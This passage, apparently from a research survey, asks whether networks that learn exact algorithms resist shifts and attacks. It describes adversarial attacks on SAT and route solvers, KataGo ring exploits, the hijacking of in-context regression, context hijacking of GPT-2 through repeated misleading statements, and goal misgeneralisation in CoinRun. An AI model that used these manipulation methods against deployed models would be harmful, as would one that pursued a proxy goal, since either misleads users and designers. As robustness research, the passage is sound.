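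A network that had learned the base-ten algorithm perfectly would get the same score on base-nine sums as one that had memorised the base-ten answers, so the drop in accuracy can't show which the models had done. Either network would be right only when neither column added up to nine or more. For random two-digit numbers in base nine, this holds for the units in 45 of 81 cases and for the other column in 28 of 64, so either network would get about 24% of the sums right.

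The drop does suggest that the model hasn't learned a more general algorithm, which takes the base as an input and carries when a column's sum reaches that base. A model that had learned this algorithm and what base nine means should have had little trouble. A defender of the absolute claim could reply, as with base rates, that this general algorithm is the real rule. That would save the claim but make it much harder to say in advance which rule a network has to learn. If a network is trained only on base-ten sums, nothing in its training data shows that the base can vary.

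Later work also uses this kind of test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs ordinary sums with sums in other bases, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base eight. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* has models choose between two worked solutions, one done in base nine and one that is described as base nine but carries at ten. A model that only checks whether a solution mentions the right base could not tell which is correct.

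### What follows from being robust to many shifts

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model (a model of which things affect which others) if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts.

The example of a barometer shows why this is plausible. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, so an agent that only ever sees working barometers can decide when to take an umbrella without knowing whether the barometer causes the rain. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the agent needs to know that this doesn't change the weather. Doing well under many such changes requires knowing a lot about what causes what.

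The theorem implies that a robust agent has a causal model, so an agent without one will do badly under at least some of the shifts. The claim about algorithms depends on the converse, that an agent with a causal model will be robust, which the theorem doesn't establish. An agent could have an accurate model and still make mistakes when using it, just as the networks in the one-bit task made mistakes with a rule they had nearly learned. A causal model of the world also differs from an algorithm for sorting or adding, so the theorem supports the claim at most by analogy.

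It is also hard to show by testing that an agent meets the condition of coping with many shifts. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, some clean and some with a little random noise, then tested them at ten increasing levels of noise. Among small networks with ordinary training, those that did best at level 4 classified 77.8% of the digits correctly at that level, but 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. Over the same three levels, the accuracy of a much larger network fell from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%.

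The networks that did best under moderate noise often did worse than others under strong noise, so choosing a network by testing it at one level could mean choosing the wrong one for the next. Visualizations of the image regions the networks relied on suggested that ordinary training had led them to use small local details, which noise easily destroys. No proof like Cai and colleagues' shows that a classifier that works at one level of noise will also work at the next.

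## Are networks trained on exact problems and games robust to adversarial inputs?

A picture of a 7 stops being a picture of a 7 if someone adds enough noise, but nobody can say exactly how much is enough. Researchers who attack image classifiers therefore usually allow only changes so faint that the right answer has almost certainly stayed the same. Exact problems don't need this restriction, because a researcher who alters a sum, for example, can add it up again. Large changes therefore test a network as fairly as small ones.

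In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to two problems much harder than addition: deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Solving the problem again after every change would take too long, so they looked for sound perturbations whose effect on the answer they could prove in advance.

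### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Researchers have reported that, for many learning tasks, making a network more robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. One possible reason is that the training requirement can conflict with the correct answers. For example, training might require the network to output "cat" for every picture within a certain distance of a cat photograph. If a picture of a dog lies within that distance, no network can meet the requirement and also classify the dog correctly.

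With sound perturbations, the same network can be both the most accurate and the most robust, because it only has to give the right answer to the altered input. Let *R* be a network's average error on ordinary inputs, and let *A* be its average error after the worst allowed change to each input, which is the quantity that adversarial training minimises. A network that computes the rule exactly makes both zero, the lowest possible value. If the attacker may also leave the input alone, *A* is never smaller than *R*, so a network with no error under attack has no ordinary error either. But a network that is right on every input the training distribution produces can still fail on altered inputs outside it.

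Geisler and colleagues add the condition that the network must be able to express the rule and have enough computing power to learn it. This condition is hard to meet here because both problems are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A network that runs for a modest number of steps will presumably get some large cases wrong, and it may then have to trade errors on common cases against errors that an attacker can exploit.

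### Attacks on logical formulas

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of *literals*, meaning variables or their negations. At least one literal in every clause must be true. For example, the formula

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (*a* or *c*)

is true when *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false.

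Anyone who knows one such solution can add or delete literals, and the formula will still have a solution as long as each clause keeps a literal that the solution makes true. For example, the first clause above can lose *b* and "not *c*" because *a* is true, and the second can lose *a* because *c* is true. If a formula has no solution, deleting literals can't create one, provided that no clause ends up empty, because each deletion removes a way to make a clause true. Adding clauses can't create a solution either, because the old clauses still have to hold.

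Geisler and colleagues used these changes to attack NeuroSAT, a graph network that Selsam and colleagues introduced in 2019. NeuroSAT has a node for each clause and each literal, passes messages between them for 26 rounds and then votes on whether the formula has a solution. Geisler and colleagues trained it on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Their generator added random clauses until a formula had no solution, then dropped the last clause to get a nearly identical formula that had a solution. Half of the formulas therefore had solutions, and crude features such as length were of little use for predicting which ones.

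The attack treats the presence of each literal in each clause as a number between 0 and 1. It repeatedly adjusts these numbers in the direction that most increases the network's error, then converts them back into present or absent. The attacker needs access to the network's weights. In the main test, the attacker could change 5% of the literals, or add 25% more clauses to a formula without a solution.

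| | 10–40 variables | 50–100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| Random changes | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| Attack | 50.0% | 39.4% |

Under attack, NeuroSAT was no more accurate on the smaller formulas than a network that always answered no.

Formulas with solutions were the easiest to attack. Changing 0.2% of the literals, or two in a formula of 1,000, made NeuroSAT miss more than half of these formulas. Random changes made almost no difference, even at the largest size compared. Ford and colleagues found the same pattern in noisy images.

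NeuroSAT's errors also show that it can answer yes without having found a solution. When the attackers deleted literals from formulas without solutions, it answered yes to 30% of them. Selsam and colleagues had suggested that NeuroSAT answers yes only once it has found a solution. Such a network could miss solutions, and most of the damage did consist of missed solutions, but it would never answer yes to a formula that had none.

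NeuroSAT is not a counterexample to the absolute claim, because it got 11% of ordinary formulas wrong and had clearly not learned an exact procedure. The experiment does show that a score of 89% can greatly overstate how well a network has learned a rule. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible. They cite a proof by Yehuda and colleagues that any efficient method of generating exactly labelled examples of an NP-hard problem covers only an easier version of it. The examples may then contain superficial clues to the answer. Geisler and colleagues also accept that the network may be unable to express a better procedure.

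Training on attacked formulas made the network slightly more robust. Geisler and colleagues continued training for ten more passes through the data, with attacks on 5% of the formulas. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, while a network trained on 10% more ordinary formulas scored 49.6%. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 89.1% to 89.6%, and both figures improved on the larger formulas, so accuracy and robustness can improve together in practice, at least by small amounts. The exception was SATLIB, an outside collection of formulas, where accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.7%, though results there varied by several points between runs.

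Stronger attacks during training might have produced a larger gain, but they harmed the network's performance, so Geisler and colleagues had to limit changes to 1% of the literals in formulas with solutions. The resulting network was still wrong on 46% of the formulas in the main attack.

### Attacks on route planning

The second problem, the travelling-salesman problem, is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Changing a map usually changes the best trip in ways that are hard to predict, but adding a city in certain places has a predictable effect.

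Take four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 10 km. The shortest round trip follows the sides and is 40 km long. Now add a fifth city 1 km outside the middle of the southern side. Visiting it between the two southern cities adds 0.2 km, whereas visiting it between any other two cities would add at least 3 km. The new shortest trip must therefore be the old one with this small detour. If the best trip visited the new city anywhere else, leaving that city out would shorten it by at least 3 km and still give a round trip of the original four, which can't be shorter than 40 km. The whole trip would then be at least 43 km long, so it wouldn't be the best. In general, if *d* is the distance between two cities, adding a city *Z* between neighbours *P* and *Q* on the best trip is safe when

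*d*(*P*, *Z*) + *d*(*Z*, *Q*) − *d*(*P*, *Q*)

is smaller than the same quantity for every other pair of cities.

Geisler and colleagues attacked two networks by adding five cities in such places. The first network predicts whether a map has a round trip of at most a given length. It was trained on maps of 20 to 40 cities, with the given length set 2% above or below that of the shortest trip. When a short enough trip existed, the attack usually made the network answer no.

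The second network plans a trip through 20 cities. After the attack, its trips were more than 2% longer than the shortest possible. A hand-written method that adds the farthest city next produces trips only 2.3% longer than the shortest on unaltered maps, so the attack removed most of the network's advantage over a much cruder method.

When Geisler and colleagues used the planning network to answer the yes-or-no question, the attack reduced its performance by only about 10%. Part of its advantage is unrelated to what it learned. It can answer yes only by producing a trip of the required length, so it never wrongly answers yes, and an attack can only make it miss a trip that exists.

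### A network built from maximum and addition

Hashemi and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by giving them operations closer to those in the algorithm. Many algorithms solve a large problem by combining answers to smaller ones, and often need only maximum and addition to do so. For instance, in a road network without loops, the longest route to a town *v* satisfies

longest(*v*) = max over roads from *u* to *v* of [longest(*u*) + length of the road].

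*Tropical attention* builds these two operations into a transformer. "Tropical" is the mathematicians' name for arithmetic in which maximum takes the place of addition and addition takes the place of multiplication. The network computes lists of numbers *q* and *k* for each item and measures the distance between two items as

*d*(*q*, *k*) = max over *t* of (*q*ₜ − *k*ₜ) − min over *t* of (*q*ₜ − *k*ₜ).

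Each item *j* has a score of −*d*, so closer items score higher. The output is the maximum over *j* of (score of *j* + value of *j*). Suppose two items have scores of 0 and −1 and values of 5 and 2. The sums are 5 and 1, so the output is 5. Softmax attention would return a weighted average of the two values, about 4.2.

Hashemi and colleagues prove that a tropical transformer can carry out algorithms of this kind exactly, with one layer per step and one attention head per graph node. The networks they trained had one layer and two heads, so the proof doesn't show that those networks could represent the full algorithms.

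The networks were trained on eleven tasks using inputs of eight elements, then tested on longer inputs, larger values and altered inputs. The tasks were all-pairs shortest paths, finding the *k*-th smallest number (Quickselect), two versions of the knapsack problem, bin packing, giving change in the fewest coins, splitting a list into two parts with nearly equal sums, finding three numbers with a given sum (3SUM), finding any subset with a given sum, finding the outer boundary of a set of points (the convex hull), and finding which nodes of a graph are connected. The scores below combine missed positives and false positives into one percentage, where 100% is perfect.

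| Task | Transformer | Longer inputs | Larger values | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset sum | Standard | 18% | 30% | 2% |
| | Tropical | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| Quickselect | Standard | 3% | 0% | 18% |
| | Tropical | 68% | 44% | 50% |
| Convex hull | Standard | 45% | 21% | 92% |
| | Tropical | 95% | 34% | 98% |
| Connected nodes | Standard | 40% | 82% | 22% |
| | Tropical | 71% | 85% | 25% |
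| 3SUM | Standard | 81% | 28% | 60% |
| | Tropical | 82% | 25% | 66% |

The subset sum results seem to support the claim strongly, since the network that handled longer lists well also handled altered ones well. The connected-nodes results count against it. The tropical network was far better than the standard transformer on larger graphs but barely better on altered ones, where a third network with an adjusted softmax beat both, at 31%. On the convex hull task, the standard transformer handled altered inputs well despite doing badly on longer ones. Taken at face value, these results suggest that generalising to larger inputs and resisting alterations don't reliably go together.

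There are good reasons not to take them at face value, though. The early version of the paper describes the third test as an adversarial attack, but according to its appendix, each input had a 0.5 probability of being altered by a random integer, and nobody searched for changes that would fool a particular network. In the published abstract, Hashemi and colleagues claim robustness to "perturbative noise" and no longer mention adversarial attacks. Robustness to random changes doesn't imply robustness to attacks, since NeuroSAT's accuracy was 86.4% under random changes and 50.0% under attack.

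The alterations may also have changed some of the right answers. According to the dataset descriptions, Hashemi and colleagues computed those answers on clean data. If the list is 1, 2 and 5 and the target is 8, the right answer is yes, because 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. If an alteration turns the 5 into 20, no subset adds up to 8 and the right answer becomes no. Scoring against the original answer would then count a correct no as an error.

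For the subset-sum task, the numbers in training ran from −5 to 5 and the targets from 1 to 10, so most random lists of eight had a subset that reached the target. If most answers in the test were also yes, a network that nearly always answered yes would have scored well without adding anything up. Random guessing would have scored far more than the standard transformer's 2%, which suggests that this network nearly always answered no. The gap between 85% and 2% may therefore reflect one network nearly always answering yes and the other no, rather than a difference in how well they had learned the task.

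The connected-nodes result is even harder to interpret. The appendix lists a probability of 0.001 for each link in training, which would leave well over 90% of the eight-node graphs without any links. The alterations switched links on or off. If each link switched with probability 0.5, the altered graph was completely random regardless of the original, so no network could have worked out the original answer from it.

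A better-designed test would still have to separate the effect of learning the procedure from the stability that tropical operations provide. These operations limit how much a change can be magnified. The limit doesn't extend to the whole network, which takes logarithms before these operations and exponentials after them, and both can magnify changes. But even a partial limit could make the output steadier.

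Testing with input changes that alter the right answer is one way to tell a network that computes the rule from one that is merely stable. Both will do well when the answer stays the same, but only the network that computes the rule will do well when it changes. Geisler and colleagues' attacks on formulas never changed the answer, so a merely stable network could have passed them. Their attacks on route planning did change the best trip.

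### Go programs and rings of stones

NeuroSAT and the small transformers were not very good at their tasks. Go programs play much better than any human, so one might expect them to be harder to fool.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties. No one can compute perfect play, but counting liberties is an exact task that any beginner can do.

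In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and searches through possible continuations. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches.

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and it could only make legal moves. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the protected version.

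The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around an enemy group, then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. Against the unprotected version, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games, although KataGo would need over an hour per move at that setting on high-end consumer hardware.

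The attacker lost to amateurs, but people could learn its method. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its search applies the rules of Go exactly and can find the capture if it examines the right moves. But the learned network guides which moves the search examines and how it evaluates the resulting positions, so an exact procedure can go wrong when it relies on a learned estimate.

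### What KataGo may be miscounting

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation for the blunders. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in most layers, each point on the board receives information only from nearby points. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

In a line of ten stones that each have one liberty of their own, the liberty total reaches 10 at the end of the line and stops. A ring has no end, so the total can go round a second time and reach 20, and the network would rate a group as safe when it was about to lose its last liberty. Wu thinks large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to favor a more complicated method that handles them.

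The evidence for this account shows that the ring matters, but not that the network counts liberties twice. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he opened the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a complete ring. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26.

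A later experiment casts doubt on the role of the convolutional design. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly. It played at about the level of top humans, but rings still fooled it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Wu's point about rare rings fits this explanation, even if his account of the counting is wrong.

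### Three attempts at a defence

After the ring attack became known, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and it started winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

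Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they used the vision transformer.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
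| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring adapted to this program | 65,536 | 78% |

More search usually helped, but not enough to make the programs safe. *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, down from 65% at 4,096. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row did far worse against deeper search, winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

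The gift attack exploits Go's rule against repeating an earlier position, rather than a ring. KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones, apparently because it can normally capture one back, but the attacker arranges the board so that the rule forbids the recapture. The network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but according to Wu, its predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. He suggests that the rule so rarely affects the outcome that the network learned to ignore it in this arrangement of stones, which is much like learning to add without learning to handle long carries.

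The nine-round defence comes close to the idea, described earlier, of an opponent who teaches a network by finding counterexamples. By the end, the defended program lost only a small percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. New attackers still beat it, all using some kind of ring. The ninth attacker needed 26% as much computing power as the defence, and the separately trained one needed under 5%. Most of the defence's computing power went into producing attackers, which took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and they also suggest training with a more varied set of opponents.

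*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers reduced the ring attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test based on 24 games. Tseng and colleagues note that this test used ring positions from the original attack. KataGo's first defence passed a comparable test against the old attacker before a retrained attacker beat it.

### What superhuman play shows

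KataGo's playing strength is good evidence that it judges ordinary positions well, but almost no evidence of how well it judges rings. If rings mattered in one game in a thousand and a program lost every such game against an equal opponent, it would lose only about one extra game in 2,000, which is too few to detect in an ordinary rating.

KataGo trained against a copy of itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, but neither copy had learned to set up the rings that would have exposed the other's mistake. Its training therefore fell well short of the idealised forms of self-play that, as Wang and colleagues note, provably converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit.

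KataGo seems never to have learned the rule for liberties, so its losses don't count against the absolute claim, which is about networks that learn the rule they need. The comparison with human players even gives the comparative claim some support. An amateur who counts the empty points around a group gets the same total whether or not the group forms a ring. Tseng and colleagues found that people could defend against the various ring attacks about equally easily, whereas a network trained to resist one kind of ring could still lose to another.

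## Can a network learn a working algorithm and still fail?

KataGo's losses seem to come from a rule it never learned. A network can also fail while carrying out a procedure that works well on ordinary inputs. The procedure may be fragile, so that one bad input ruins the answer, or the network may skillfully pursue the wrong goal.

### One altered example

A network doing *in-context learning* works out a task from solved examples in its input, without changing its weights. In a simple case, the examples are pairs of numbers related by *y* = *wx*. The network has to find the slope *w* and apply it to a new number, the query *q*.

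It could do this by gradient descent, the method that usually trains networks themselves. Start from a guess of *w* = 0. The squared error on one example is ½(*wx* − *y*)², and its derivative at *w* = 0 is −*xy*, so moving *w* in the direction of *xy* reduces the error. Averaging over *M* examples and taking a single step gives *w* = (step/*M*) × Σ *yᵢxᵢ*, and therefore

prediction = (step/*M*) × Σ *yᵢxᵢq*.

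One layer of *linear attention* (attention without the softmax function) can compute this formula directly by adding up the examples' *y* values, each weighted by the product of its *x* and the query. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) shows that no such layer can do better on this kind of problem, so ordinary training pushes the layer toward this procedure.

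*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) shows that the procedure is very easy to *hijack*, meaning that an attacker can make the network output any chosen number by altering the examples. Suppose there are four examples with *x* = 1, −1, 1, −1 and *y* = 2, −2, 2, −2, a step size of 1 and a query *q* = 1. Each product *yᵢxᵢq* is 2, so the prediction is 8/4 = 2, which is correct. To change the prediction to 100, an attacker needs the products to add up to 400. The three unaltered examples contribute 6, so changing the first *y* to 394 is enough.

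Two other procedures give 2 on the original examples. *Least squares* chooses the slope Σ *yᵢxᵢ* / Σ *xᵢ*², which minimizes the total squared error. The other takes the median of the ratios *y*/*x*.

| Examples | One gradient step | Least squares | Median of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First *y* changed to 394 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| First *x* changed to 197 | 100 | 0.01 | 2 |
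| Every *x* and *y* doubled | 8 | 2 | 2 |

All three algorithms solve the task, and no test on clean examples like the original ones could distinguish them. Only the median withstands both attacks, and it does so as long as the attacker alters fewer than half of the examples.

Training on clean data does not favour the median, and noise in the data can make the median a worse choice. When every *x* is 1 or −1, least squares takes the mean of the ratios. If the *y* values contain normally distributed noise, the median needs about 57% more examples than the mean to be equally accurate in large samples. A network trained to minimise its average error on such data should therefore move away from the robust procedure.

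Anwar and colleagues prove that the first attack works in general. When each input has several numbers, the products *xᵢq* become *xᵢ*ᵀ*Wq*, where *W* is a learned matrix. The prediction is still a sum with one term per example, so an attacker can hold the other terms fixed and solve for the one that gives the desired total. This fails only if *x*ᵀ*Wq* is exactly zero for the altered example, which has probability zero when the inputs are random. The attacker can replace any one example and keep either its *x* or its *y* looking ordinary. The result holds at every point in training, so stopping early or training longer doesn't prevent the attack.

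Whether these hijackings count as errors depends on how we define the task. For the altered examples, the correct answer is 100 if the task is to find the least-squares slope of whatever examples arrive, but 2 if the task is to recover the slope that produced the three unaltered examples. As with sums in a new base, a defender of the absolute claim could say that the rule has changed. But before anyone altered the data, most people who wanted the slope would have accepted least squares as the algorithm for finding it.

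The last row of the table is an error by any definition, since all four examples still lie on a line with a slope of 2. A single step of fixed size gives the right slope only when the average of *x*² matches the value the step size was set for. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) similarly reports that a trained linear transformer fails in settings where least squares does well. The transformer's training prompts all drew their *x* values from the same distribution, so training did not penalise a step size that suited only that distribution.

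### Attacks on larger transformers

Standard transformers can do more than take one gradient step. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows by construction that they can approximate several textbook methods, including least squares and ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small slopes. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on problems with 20 numbers per input, and they did about as well as least squares. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, when least squares makes no error, and 0.0006 with 40. The slopes were very different from any in training, so the paper concludes that the network had learned an algorithm rather than memorised answers.

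Anwar and colleagues attacked transformers trained in the same way, with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They were much smaller than GPT-2 and were trained only on regression problems. The researchers picked some of the 40 examples, set them to zero and then adjusted them over 100 steps to bring the output closer to the target. Altering the *x* values of one example was enough to get very close. Attacks on *y* values generally had to alter several examples, whereas one is enough against the linear transformer. Giving the network more examples helped if the attacker could alter a fixed number of them, but not if the attacker could alter a fixed proportion.

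Adversarial training made these networks much more robust. It worked about equally well whether Anwar and colleagues used it from the start or added it at the end of ordinary training. Networks trained against changes to three examples were also much more robust when an attacker changed seven. Training against altered *x* values reduced accuracy on clean prompts only a little, while training against altered *y* values reduced it somewhat more. Anwar and colleagues tested the hardened networks with new attacks, but generated them with the same general method they had used in training. They also warn that linear regression is a simple task. It isn't known what procedure the hardened networks use, though it would have to limit the influence of odd examples in some way, as the median does.

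*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies attacks on the query instead of the examples, in tasks where a network must sort inputs into two overlapping classes. Suppose each input has two independent measurements. In one class, the first averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the other class, the averages are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. The measurements are equally informative, and the most accurate rule for clean inputs multiplies the second by 10 to put it on the same scale as the first. But the rule also multiplies any change an attacker makes to the second measurement by 10, so an attacker who can move an input by a distance of 0.13 can cause many errors.

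Kumano's formula for the best rule under attack weights each measurement by

mean / (variance + τ),

where τ grows with the attacker's reach. Here τ is 0.1, which makes the two weights equal:

| Rule | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 92% | 69% |
| Best under attack | 86% | 82% |

Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially trained on many such tasks, can come arbitrarily close to the second rule on a new task when given only clean examples of it. A transformer with ordinary training can't, however much data it gets. Geisler and colleagues avoided this conflict between accuracy and robustness because their problems had exact answers. In Kumano's tasks the classes overlap, so even the best rule misclassifies some examples, and a network has to accept more of some kinds of mistake to reduce others.

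### What attacks reveal about the algorithm

The attacks can also test which algorithm a network has learned. In the first table, changing *x* to 197 moves the gradient step's answer to 100 but the least-squares answer to 0.01. If an unknown network answered 100, we could rule out least squares. A matching answer is weaker evidence, because different algorithms can give the same answer. For example, changing *y* to 394 moves both answers to 100.

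Anwar and colleagues first tried attacks calculated from the gradient-step formula. As expected, these made trained linear transformers give the answer the attacker chose. The same attacks made the GPT-2-style transformers much less accurate but didn't make them give the chosen answer, so these transformers were probably not taking a single gradient step.

The transformers' predictions diverged more from those of least squares the further the attacker's target was from the right answer. Attacks designed against least squares affected some of the transformers similarly, but attacks designed against the transformers affected least squares quite differently. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares doesn't.

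Attacks also transferred poorly between some transformers that differed only in their random seed. They transferred well between networks with three or six layers, but worse as the networks got larger. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger networks may learn different algorithms for the same task, even though all of them do about equally well on ordinary prompts.

This evidence is indirect. Anwar and colleagues accept that the networks might be carrying out the same algorithm in different ways, and nobody has reverse-engineered them to check. Getting a second network to produce one particular wrong answer is also a demanding test, which two networks could fail because of small differences in how they approximate the same method. A network could also compute least squares closely on ordinary prompts but do something else on prompts far from the training data, such as attacked ones, although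 its behavior on those prompts is what matters for robustness.

Other studies cast doubt on the least-squares account without using attacks. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) rejects it outright. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on systems of 20 equations in five unknowns, then changed the distribution of the target values. Gradient descent should handle this change easily, but the transformer did poorly. A different architecture, applied repeatedly, had an error 10,000 times smaller.

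In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim (2025) found the same pattern with polynomials. Networks that were nearly perfect on familiar prompts got much worse when the inputs or the functions changed, although the examples contained no noise and completely determined the answer. Naim traces this to the network's final normalisation, which limits the size of its outputs, and to its attention, which concentrates on a few of the examples. A network with limited outputs can't compute least squares when the right answer is above the limit. The limit could therefore make the network less robust to domain shift, but it could also make it slightly more robust to attack, since it would presumably stop an attacker from forcing an arbitrarily large answer.

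There is some evidence on the other side. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that can calculate the least-squares answer directly, and reports on trained networks that mainly used this method. But those networks were trained to output the least-squares answer, seemed to use another mechanism too, and were tested only on queries like those in training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) concludes that theorists have not settled why in-context learning works, even on problems where it does.

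### Do deeper networks resist hijacking better?

Anwar and colleagues found that adding layers did not consistently improve robustness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* that deeper transformers are more robust. The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks.

Li and colleagues begin by observing that true statements can mislead a language model. GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the statement that Nadal is not good at playing basketball is repeated enough times at the start of the prompt, the model answers "basketball". The 12-layer version needed two repetitions, the 24-layer version eight and the 36-layer version eleven. These versions also differ in width and total size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

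The theory replaces the sentences with points on either side of a boundary. The attacker repeats one correctly labelled example that lies as close as possible to the query but just across the boundary, so that it has the opposite label. Before it reads any examples, the network already has a roughly correct idea of where the boundary is, much as GPT-2 already associates Nadal with tennis. Each layer then takes one gradient step. Li and colleagues show that the best step size shrinks as layers are added, so a deeper network approaches its answer more gradually. Their upper limit on the error rate is

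*c*₁ − *c*₂(1 − *a*/*L*)^*L*,

where *L* is the number of layers, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants, and *a* grows with the number of misleading examples and shrinks with the number of examples per training prompt. If *a* is 0.5, the part in brackets, raised to the power *L*, is 0.5 for one layer and 0.60 for eight, but it never exceeds 0.61. Nearly all of the promised gain therefore comes from the first few layers. A lower limit on the error rate doesn't by itself prove a lower error rate, but the linear transformers that Li and colleagues trained did hold up better when they were deeper. Enough misleading examples still reduced their accuracy to that of a coin toss.

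| | Anwar and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a number | Choose between two classes |
| Altered examples | Any values, true or false | One true example near the boundary, repeated |
| Network's starting point | No preferred slope | A roughly correct boundary |
| Networks tested for depth | GPT-2-style transformers | Linear transformers |
| Effect of more layers | No consistent gain | Fewer errors |

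The network's starting point probably matters a lot. If it begins with a nearly right answer, taking smaller steps keeps it closer to that answer when the examples are misleading. In Anwar and colleagues' task, slopes in every direction were equally likely, so the network had only the examples to infer the slope from. The attacker could also make an altered example as extreme as necessary, whereas a true example near the boundary can't be.

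### The right skill and the wrong target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks that played video games skilfully but pursued the wrong target. They used *reinforcement learning*, which trains a network, called an agent, to choose actions by rewarding it for the results of those actions.

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to play well, including on new levels. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

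They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent's skills carry over to new conditions, but it uses them to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. The reward was correct, but going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, just as position and shape had worked equally well for the network that told stars from moons.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

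The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than the right-hand side, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training method also uses a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was removed. The two components had therefore learned different wrong targets from the same rewards.

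The same thing happened in other games:

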